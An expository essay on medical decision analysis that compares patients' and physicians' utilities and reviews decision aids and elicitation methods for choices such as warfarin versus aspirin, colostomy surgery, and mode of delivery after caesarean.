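Adapted utilities are also awkward for cost-effectiveness analysis, as *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* describes. The closer patients rate their condition to full health, the less there is to gain from treating it. An operation to reverse a colostomy would gain 0.085 with E's utilities and 0.196 with F's. A health service that used E's utilities everywhere would create colostomies more readily and be less willing to pay to reverse them.

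I think it is better to treat part of the disagreement as a forecast. How F will feel in three years is a question of fact, and F can be wrong about it, just as an expert can be wrong about a probability. The doctor can tell F how people with colostomies rate their lives, and F can decide how much weight to give those ratings. Suppose F then expects a utility of 0.70 for the first year, while learning to manage the bag, and 0.915 for every later year. Over ten years the average is 0.894, which is above the switching point of 0.857, so F should now choose surgery. If F has another illness and expects to live only two years, there is less time to benefit from adapting. The average is then 0.808, and radiotherapy is still better.

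That calculation allows F to decide that the forecast isn't relevant. Some people don't adapt, and F is the one who has to consent to the operation and live through the first year.

### Doctors and patients in other decisions

Comparisons of patients' and physicians' utilities began with lung cancer, for which surgery offers better long-term survival than radiotherapy but carries a risk of dying in the operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer, using the lotteries that Bursztajn and Hamm later criticised, and found them quite averse to any risk of immediate death. When the team combined these attitudes with the survival figures, radiotherapy was the better choice for several of the patients.

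A patient who wants above all to be alive in five years should choose surgery, while one who wants to see a grandchild born this spring should choose radiotherapy. A doctor who recommends whichever treatment has the higher five-year survival rate assumes that both patients have the first one's utilities.

Three years later the same team studied cancer of the larynx. About 60% of patients survived three years after having the larynx removed, but they lost their normal speech. Radiotherapy preserved the voice, but only 30% to 40% survived. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 business executives, and calculated that about 20% would choose radiotherapy to keep their voices. If only survival at three years counts, and 35% survive radiotherapy, choosing it makes sense for someone who values life without normal speech at less than 35 ÷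 60, or 0.58, of life with it. *Speech and Survival* (Wise, Fried and colleagues, 1982), a set of letters about the work, included the objection that none of the volunteers had the disease, and that anxiety or depression would affect the decisions of someone who did.

Unlike those two studies, *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues, 2001) reports face-to-face interviews with doctors as well as patients, held in Nova Scotia. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Warfarin and aspirin lower the risk of a stroke but make bleeding more likely. The team asked 63 physicians who treated the condition and 61 patients at high risk of developing it how many strokes a drug would have to prevent to be worth taking, and how many extra bleeds they would accept.

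| Threshold per 100 people over two years | Patients: average (standard deviation) | Physicians: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes warfarin must prevent | 1.8 (1.9) | 2.5 (1.6) |
| Fewest strokes aspirin must prevent | 1.3 (1.3) | 1.6 (1.5) |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable on warfarin | 17.4 (7.1) | 10.3 (6.1) |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable on aspirin | 14.7 (8.5) | 6.7 (6.2) |

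All the differences except the one for strokes on aspirin were statistically significant. If warfarin would prevent 2 strokes per 100 people, the average patient would want it, but the average physician would not think it worthwhile.

On strokes, patients differed far more among themselves than they did from physicians. The standard deviation among patients was 1.9, while the gap between the two groups' averages was only 0.7. On bleeding, the standard deviation and the gap were about equal. If the patients' answers followed a bell curve, two patients picked at random would differ by about 8 bleeds on average, compared with a gap of 7.1 between the average patient and the average physician. A physician picked at random would accept more bleeds than a randomly chosen patient more than one time in five. Replacing the physicians' average with the patients' would therefore remove a real bias but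 still give many patients the wrong threshold. A review of atrial fibrillation studies by Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues also found that preferences varied substantially between patients and often differed from the guidelines.

Nease and colleagues (1995) found the same kind of variation in angina, chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart. Doctors grade it from class I to class IV by how much it limits activity. Using time trade-offs, the team found a 33% chance that a patient with class II angina was more bothered by it than a patient with class III or IV. The chance would be 50% if the grade were unrelated to how much angina bothered patients. Random error in the assessments did not explain the variation. A program that assigned each class a single utility, as a physician might, would often be wrong about which of two patients was more bothered by angina.

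### Which way do doctors err?

The direction of the difference between patients' and doctors' utilities changes from one decision to the next, so a builder cannot correct doctors' utilities by a fixed amount. In *Trading treatment toxicity for survival in locally advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, the researchers raised the survival advantage of a more toxic treatment until each person would choose it. With a 10-point advantage in three-year survival, 60% of patients would consider it, compared with only 15% of staff. In kidney cancer, doctors were more willing than patients to accept toxicity. According to *Preferences for Renal Cell Carcinoma Pharmacological Treatment*, oncologists would accept a 4.2% rise in the risk of serious side effects for an extra month of survival, while patients would accept 3.0%.

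Doctors can also be right about what patients prefer. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, physicians' predictions of their patients' preferences largely matched the patients' own answers to the same questions. The lung cancer staff, by contrast, were stating the advantage they themselves would need. A builder who has to rely on doctors would do better to ask them to predict patients' preferences, as Heckerman suggested when he proposed an expert clinician.

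### Pancreatic cancer in 2026

In the most recent comparison, *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026) followed patients making real decisions about pancreatic cancer that had spread, at ten Dutch expert centres. The main options were FOLFIRINOX, an intensive chemotherapy combination; NABGEM, a two-drug combination; and best supportive care, which relieves symptoms without attacking the cancer. Patients received a one-page summary, could use an online tool at home, and then returned for a second consultation. Most had time to reflect before deciding, typically about four days.

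The team offered the aid to 227 patients, and 135 used the online part. For 59 of them, the team could compare the patient's first treatment preference with the oncologist's preference after the first consultation. The two preferences differed in 22 cases (37%).

| Patient's preference | Patients | Oncologist preferred something else | Patients whose final treatment matched their preference |
|---|---|---|---|
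| FOLFIRINOX | 27 | 2 (7%) | 91% |
| NABGEM | 22 | 11 (50%) | 57% |
| Best supportive care | 10 | 9 (90%) | 44% |

Before the aid came into use, only 3% of the clinicians surveyed had expected patients to choose more often against their preference.

The 90% figure comes from only ten patients. Doctors were unlikely to offer the aid to someone who clearly needed supportive care alone, so the sample was mostly people for whom the oncologist had chemotherapy in mind. Anyone in it who preferred supportive care was almost bound to disagree with the oncologist. Some oncologists may also have answered the question as if the patient had already decided to have active treatment. Finally, a preference for a treatment isn't a utility, because two people with identical utilities can prefer different treatments if one expects the drugs to work better.

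Fewer than half of the patients who preferred supportive care received it, while every patient whose clinician preferred it did. Some of those patients may have changed their minds, which Graus and colleagues could not determine, and they don't regard every difference as a failure. But a program that used these oncologists' preferences would have recommended chemotherapy to most of the patients who, after several days' thought, didn't want it.

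### The case for using physicians' utilities

The best argument for using physicians' utilities, as for using Nathwani's, is that physicians know what the outcomes are like. Boyd's result supports this argument, since the specialists' utilities agreed with those of the patients who had a colostomy. The specialists may have seen enough of these patients to know that most cope. But they may also have had a professional reason to think well of the operation they recommend, and the patients who return for check-ups may be the ones who did best.

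Specialists' knowledge of daily life with a condition is also less complete than their knowledge of survival. For *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy-related problems*, researchers asked 156 surgeons, nurses, trainees and students from 17 countries to pick the seven problems that most affect patients with a colostomy, and to rank responses that patients had already ranked. About half gave rankings that matched the patients' poorly. Almost 80% picked how often the bag needs changing, which isn't among the seven items in the score built from patients' answers, and only 30% picked stool consistency, which is one of the seven. Jeong and Cairns reviewed a study by Miller in which professionals valued surgery for recurrent rectal cancer at 0.69 and patients valued it at 0.83. For pain and complications, professionals gave a value of 0.50 and patients 0.78.

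Doctors can pass on what they know, such as cure rates, and patients can hear from people who live with a colostomy, as Miles and colleagues recommend. But doctors have no comparable way to acquire a patient's feelings about speech, children or an early death.

The second argument is that physicians' utilities are more stable. Bursztajn and Hamm expected people who had recently become seriously ill to feel fear and denial, which could raise or lower their willingness to take risks. Such patients might focus too much on themselves and forget the effects on their families. A patient might disagree a month later with a utility they gave on the day of diagnosis.

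Patients' answers can still be quite steady. In *Using a treatment-tradeoff method to elicit preferences*, lung cancer patients answered the same trade-off questions twice. Their first and second scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.94, and most patients chose the same treatment both times, although thresholds varied widely between patients. Specialists' numbers aren't necessarily steadier, since Nathwani's own value for a small risk of death doubled between his two sessions. When fear distorts patients' answers, Bursztajn and Hamm recommended a supportive conversation, modelled on a good psychiatric interview, to help patients express their more considered values.

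A stable utility does not help if it comes from someone other than the patient. Stiggelbout, a cancer researcher at Leiden, concluded from the differences between groups that medical decision makers should interview patients instead of proxies.

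## Systems that ask each patient for utilities

A decision model can use a patient's own utilities without a redesign. In an influence diagram, the probabilities stay the same and the patient's answers replace the numbers in the utility table. But someone has to ask the patient, and the patient has to understand the questions. The Pathfinder team thought this would take too long. Other researchers tried it, several of them with the choice between warfarin and aspirin for atrial fibrillation, which is a good test because it is a long-term decision and there is time to discuss it.

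### A program for choosing warfarin

Thomson, Robinson and colleagues (2002), in *Development and description of a decision analysis based decision support tool*, describe a program that a GP or practice nurse works through with the patient. It has three parts:

1. **Utilities.** The patient answers standard gambles about the relevant health states. Robinson, Thomson and colleagues, in *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes*, used this method for five states: warfarin managed by a GP, warfarin managed by a hospital, a major bleed, a mild stroke and a severe stroke.
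2. **Risks.** The program estimates the patient's chance of a stroke with the Framingham equation, a formula that predicts stroke from a person's risk factors. It presents the estimate alongside the benefits and risks of warfarin from published studies.
3. **Recommendation.** A Markov model follows an imaginary patient who can move from one health state to another at regular intervals, with a probability for each move. It adds up the time spent in each state, weighted by the patient's utility for that state, and favours the treatment with the highest total.

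An invented example shows how the answers affect the recommendation. Patients G and H have the same medical risks. Each year, they each have an 8% chance of dying of something other than a stroke. Their yearly chance of a severe stroke is 2% on aspirin and 1% on warfarin. After a severe stroke, the chance of dying is 20% a year.

On aspirin, they can expect 1 ÷ (0.08 + 0.02) = 10 years without a stroke. They also have a 20% chance of eventually having one and then living 5 more years on average, which adds 1 year. On warfarin, the same calculation gives 11.11 years without a stroke and 0.56 years after one.

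A stroke-free year on aspirin has a utility of 1. A stroke-free year on warfarin is worth less because of the blood tests and the chance of a bleed, which H minds much more than G does.

| | Patient G | Patient H |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a year on warfarin | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Utility of a year after a severe stroke | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total for aspirin | 10.10 | 10.40 |
| Total for warfarin | 10.94 | 10.22 |
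| Advice | Warfarin | Aspirin |

With these risks, warfarin is better for anyone whose utility for a year on it is above 0.90 + 0.04 × their utility for a year after a severe stroke. For H, that threshold is 0.916. H would accept a risk of death of up to 10% to avoid warfarin, which gives a utility of 0.90, just below the threshold. If H had said 8%, the advice would have been to take warfarin, so a change of about two percentage points in H's answer to a question about gambling with death is enough to change the recommendation.

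In a small feasibility study, older patients could complete the program, and both patients and clinicians welcomed the information about risks. But the program took time and training to use, and Thomson and colleagues thought it would best suit a few clinicians who used it often enough to keep up their skills.

### Forty-four minutes

The team then began a randomised trial with three groups. One used the full program. Another used a shorter version, which showed patients their own risks but didn't ask for utilities. The third received advice from a GP, based on paper guidelines that the team had derived from the same decision analysis.

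This design could have helped show how much it matters whose utilities a system uses. The guidelines and the full program shared a model, so differences in their advice would have come largely from using the patient's own values instead of general ones.

Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007), in *Medical communication and technology*, filmed 29 of the first 31 consultations.

| Version | Consultations filmed | Median length | Middle half of consultations |
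|---|---|---|---|
| Paper guidelines | 10 | 21 minutes | 19–26 minutes |
| Short program | 11 | 31 minutes | 16–41 minutes |
| Full program | 8 | 44 minutes | 39–55 minutes |

The standard gambles typically took about 15 minutes, or 35% of a consultation with the full program, while an ordinary GP appointment lasted about 10 minutes. Consultations didn't get shorter as the doctors gained experience. A single GP delivered each version, so some of the difference in length may be due to the doctor rather than the program, but that can't explain why the gambles alone took longer than a normal appointment.

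The extra time did not make the conversation more equal either. In the ten minutes before the decision, the GP made 64% of the remarks with the full program and 60% with the guidelines, a difference that could be due to chance.

The larger problem was that patients found the gambles confusing and uncomfortable. After observing and interviewing 30 participants, the researchers concluded in *Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial* that the exercise was unlikely to produce valid data on what patients valued. The team dropped the full program after eight consultations. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002), dates the decision to October 2003.

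The patients in the films were in a much worse position than Nathwani had been. Their median age was 72, they were seeing an unfamiliar doctor, and they had a quarter of an hour to answer questions about risking death. Most were already taking warfarin, so some may not have realized that they had a decision to make.

### Did the advice differ, and did patients take it?

Protheroe and colleagues (2000), in *The impact of patients' preferences on the treatment of atrial fibrillation*, had more success getting patients through a decision analysis. They approached a random sample of 260 people aged 70 to 85 with atrial fibrillation from eight general practices in Avon, England. Of the 195 who were eligible, 97 took part. The team combined each person's utilities and risks in a decision tree.

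The analysis favoured warfarin for 59 of the 97 patients (61%), considerably fewer than would have been treated under published guidelines. Agreement between the analysis and the guidelines had a kappa of 0.25 or less, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The analysis's recommendations also differed from what doctors were prescribing.

| | Taking warfarin | Not taking warfarin |
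|---|---|---|
| Analysis favoured warfarin | 31 | 28 |
| Analysis did not favour warfarin | 17 | 21 |

Doctors' prescribing decisions matched the analysis in 52 of the 97 patients, or 54%. If doctors had given out the same 48 prescriptions at random, their decisions would have matched in about 50% of patients. Using patients' utilities would have led to fewer prescriptions than the guidelines recommended but more than doctors were writing, and the prescriptions would have gone to different people.

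van der Weijden, Légaré and colleagues (2010), in *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?*, explain a standard that helps to interpret the gap between the analysis and the guidelines. In GRADE, a system for rating medical recommendations, a strong recommendation means that most informed patients would choose the treatment, and a weak one means that choices will vary with patients' values. If the Avon utilities were accurate, warfarin deserved only a weak recommendation for many patients of this age. But half of those eligible did not take part, and people willing to sit through a decision analysis may have unusual views about treatment.

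Protheroe and colleagues compared the analysis with prescriptions that patients already had, so they could not show whether patients would follow its advice. In the feasibility study of the Newcastle program, patients' decisions did not always match the model's recommendation, although patients seemed less torn about the decision and were satisfied with the process. A patient's decision alone doesn't show whether they departed from the model because the gambles had misrepresented their values, because the model left out something they cared about, or because they didn't trust a calculation.

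The Newcastle trial went ahead with the short program and the guidelines. Thomson, Eccles and colleagues report the results for 109 patients in *A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment*. Patients who used the program had slightly lower decision conflict immediately afterwards (by 0.18 points, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34). Decision conflict is a questionnaire score for how uncertain a person feels about a choice.

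The effect on treatment was much larger. Among patients not already on the drug, 4 of the 16 who used the program started warfarin, compared with 15 of the 16 who received advice from the guidelines. Kaner and colleagues had written a few months earlier that the trial found no difference in treatment decisions. They may have been counting all the patients, most of whom were taking warfarin before the trial began.

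Thomson and colleagues warned that the program had reduced the use of an effective treatment, which might harm patients' health. Whether it did harm depends on why 12 of the 16 declined. If they understood the risks and minded warfarin as much as H does, aspirin was better for them. If they misunderstood the risks, some of them may now have a stroke that they very much wanted to avoid. *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy* attributes the underuse of such drugs partly to patients and clinicians misjudging their risks and benefits, so some of the 12 may have misjudged them too.

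A lower decision conflict score doesn't settle this, because someone can feel sure about a choice that conflicts with their own values. With valid utilities for each patient, the team could have calculated whether declining warfarin had the higher expected utility for that person, but the short program didn't collect them. The trial also can't separate the effect of the information from that of the doctor, because one GP advised patients directly from the guidelines and another discussed the options with the program's help.

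In *Cost effectiveness of preference based antithrombotic therapy*, another group estimated what patients would gain if doctors used their utilities. They projected ten years of treatment under two policies: warfarin for everyone, or whichever of warfarin and aspirin gave each patient more quality-adjusted life. In the projection, the second policy improved quality-adjusted survival and saved money for patients with at most one additional risk factor for stroke. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the model used to score the results was also used to choose the better option for each patient. The projection also assumes that the utilities are right, which the Newcastle patients' confusion put in doubt.

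### Birth after a caesarean

A larger trial avoided the gambles by using a rating scale. Women who have had a caesarean must decide whether to plan another or attempt a vaginal birth, and each option has risks for mother and baby. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) describes two computer programs to help them decide. One explained the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other described the outcomes without probabilities and asked the woman to place each one on a line from 0 to 1. It then combined her ratings with the probabilities in a decision tree she couldn't see, and printed a "preferred option".

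In *Two decision aids for mode of delivery*, Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 742 women in England and Scotland to one of the programs or to usual care.

| | Change in decisional conflict compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | Vaginal births |
|---|---|---|
| Information program | −6.2 points (−8.7 to −3.7) | Similar to usual care |
| Decision analysis | −4.0 points (−6.5 to −1.5) | 37%, against 30% with usual care |

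Both programs reduced decisional conflict, measured on a 100-point scale. Before the trial, Montgomery considered differences of about 5 to 7.5 points important. The information program reached that range and the decision analysis fell short, though their confidence intervals overlap. Asking for utilities and printing a recommendation therefore brought no clear extra benefit on this measure.

The rise in vaginal births amounts to about 17 extra in a group of around 250 women. After adjustment, the odds of a vaginal birth were 1.42 times as high with the decision analysis, but the confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 2.14, so the result is also compatible with no effect. Montgomery and colleagues wrote that the approach might substantially affect national caesarean rates, but that would follow only if the effect is real.

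The advice could hardly conflict with the guidelines, because under British guidance doctors were already supposed to consider each woman's preferences. It's harder to know whether women followed the advice, because the birth rates are for whole groups and don't match each woman's delivery to her printout. Even a woman who plans a vaginal birth may need an emergency caesarean.

The protocol did include interviews with about 30 women, some of whom would say how they felt about the recommended option compared with what they had wanted before. In the pilot study, *Decision-making about mode of delivery after previous caesarean section* (2007), women generally welcomed the programs, but a woman can find a program useful without agreeing that its recommendation reflects her values.

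The rating scale may also have pushed the advice toward vaginal birth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planned vaginal birth carries an extra 1-in-1,000 risk of a catastrophe that a woman rates at 0, and a planned caesarean carries an extra 1-in-10 chance of a slow recovery. If she rates a slow recovery at 0.95 on the scale, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, five times the 0.001 from the catastrophe, so the program recommends a vaginal birth. But in a standard gamble she might accept at most a 1-in-1,000 risk of death to avoid the slow recovery. The expected loss from a slow recovery would then be only 0.0001, and the program would recommend a caesarean.

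People can't mark very small losses on a rating scale drawn as a line. Nathwani rated two weeks of needless antibiotics at 5 micromorts, which would be 0.0005 millimetres from the top of a 10-centimetre line. Anyone who makes a visible mark gives a minor harm far more weight than that. A rating scale therefore tends to favour an option with rare grave harms over one with common minor harms.

### Asking only the questions that could change the advice

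Another way to save time is to keep the gambles but ask fewer of them, as Urszula Chajewska and colleagues proposed in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (1998). They took a database of other people's utilities, grouped similar people into clusters, and found a short series of simple questions for placing a new patient in one of them. The program could then use that cluster's utilities for the patient. They reported promising results on a small database from prenatal diagnosis.

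Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr went further in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). They treated a new patient's utilities as uncertain, in the same way that a diagnostic program treats the disease as uncertain. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the patient's utilities, which can come from a database of similar people.
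2. Find the treatment with the highest expected utility, averaging over the possible utilities as well as the medical outcomes.
3. Calculate the value of information of each question the program could ask.
4. Ask the most valuable question and revise the distribution in light of the answer.
5. Repeat until the expected loss from making a recommendation now, without further questions, falls below a limit set in advance.

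Pathfinder chose the next finding to look for in much the same way.

In the colostomy example from the previous section, radiotherapy cured 60% of patients, and surgery was better for anyone whose utility for life with a colostomy was above 0.857. Suppose that, according to the database, a new patient is equally likely to resemble E, with a utility of 0.915, or F, with 0.804. The average is 0.8595, so without asking the patient anything, the program would narrowly recommend surgery. That is the wrong choice for F, who would lose 0.0372 in expected utility, so the expected loss from not asking is half of that, or 0.0186.

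Asking each patient one question, whether they would accept a 14% risk of immediate death to be rid of a colostomy, removes the loss. F would say yes and E would say no. The program doesn't need to find the exact utility, which could take several more gambles. If radiotherapy cured only 50% of patients, surgery would be better for both, and the program wouldn't need to ask.

In the warfarin example, the switching point lies between 0.90 and 0.94 if the patient's utility for life after a severe stroke is between 0 and 1. A program could therefore ask about warfarin first, and ask about strokes only if the answer fell within that range. G would need to answer only one question.

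If nobody in the database resembles the new patient, the program may wrongly conclude that no answer could change the advice, and stop too soon. Asking fewer questions also doesn't make a gamble easier to understand. When a single answer decides the treatment, a patient who misunderstands the question gets the wrong advice, and no later answer corrects it.

### Ratings in place of gambles

Researchers have kept building tools that use individual preferences. *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models* (Fusiak, Sarpari and colleagues, 2025) identified 45 of them in a September 2023 literature search, nearly half dating from 2017 or later. Four were for atrial fibrillation.

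Eight of the 45 used Markov models. Fourteen used multi-criteria decision analysis, in which patients weight the features of a treatment, such as its effectiveness or how easy it is to take, instead of valuing each possible outcome. Fusiak and colleagues concluded that developers had involved patients and clinicians too little, and called for more testing in real clinics.

In *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets*, Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput (2026) try to make the questioning short and simple enough for an ordinary consultation. Their spreadsheet, PUSH, uses the standard EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, which describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 health states.

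Health economists usually value these states for a whole population, by asking many people to choose between pairs of them. PUSH instead works out one patient's utility for every state, and replaces the choices with ratings:

- The patient places slight, moderate and severe problems on a line from extreme problems (0) to no problems (100).
- The patient rates how important it is to avoid the worst level of each dimension.
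- The patient says how strongly they would prefer the worst possible state to being dead, or the reverse, on a seven-point scale.

Multiplying the answers about levels and dimensions gives the loss of utility for each problem. Rescaling all the losses with the answer about death then gives being dead a utility of 0. The method assumes that slight pain, for instance, is as bad relative to extreme pain as slight trouble walking is relative to being unable to walk. But it avoids one mistake of the oestrogen study, whose interviewers asked how important each kind of outcome was without saying how bad it would be.

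The clinician then predicts the patient's state after each treatment. In the paper's example, a patient with severe depression and some physical problems has a current utility of 0.63.

| Option | Predicted change after three months | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Depression becomes extreme | 0.54 |
| Medication | Depression becomes slight, but pain and difficulty with usual activities rise to moderate | 0.60 |
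| Cognitive behaviour therapy | Depression becomes moderate | 0.69 |

The answer to the question about death never changes the ranking of these options, because it rescales every loss by the same factor. It does matter if a treatment could kill. Suppose the option worth 0.69 were an operation with a 5% risk of death. Its expected utility would be 0.95 × 0.69 = 0.66, higher than the 0.63 for staying in the current state. A patient with the same ratings who very strongly preferred the worst state to death would value the current state at 0.80 and the result of the operation at 0.83. The operation's expected utility would then be 0.95 × 0.83 = 0.79, so it wouldn't be worth the risk.

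In PUSH, the clinician enters only the most likely state for each treatment, so the spreadsheet doesn't calculate an expected utility over all possible outcomes. This is a more serious weakness than its rating scales, though it may do little harm when a treatment usually relieves symptoms. But G and H would probably never have a stroke on either drug, so a clinician would enter a stroke-free state for both drugs, and PUSH would not count warfarin's reduction in stroke risk. A version that let the clinician enter several states with their probabilities would solve this but would add work to the consultation.

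Dowie and colleagues defend rating scales as practical, though they note the common criticism that ratings don't measure utilities under uncertainty. They cite a review in which researchers found the scales easier than gambles, with fewer errors. The online research tool they adapted, which uses choices, took participants about nine minutes on average, and they expect it would take much longer with a real patient in a clinic. A rival method requires at least 20 comparisons between pairs of states, and almost half of one group of its users found the questions difficult.

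A British survey that used the same research tool also gives a strong reason to ask each patient. Preferences differed between groups defined by characteristics such as age, having children and the importance of religion, but all these characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation between people. Replacing Pathfinder's one representative patient with a separate one for each age group would therefore gain little. A program like Chajewska's would do better to classify patients by their answers than by their age.

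PUSH also shows the patient's utilities beside the average for their country. If a health service refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient can see whether it would have been best for them, and so whether they are giving something up for others.

Dowie and colleagues have tested PUSH only informally, with colleagues and friends, and published it as a prototype for discussion before a trial. They argue that researchers should compare it with the way doctors now find out what patients want, not with an ideal method. If the Avon prescriptions were typical, that standard is low, since they matched patients' utilities little more often than chance would.
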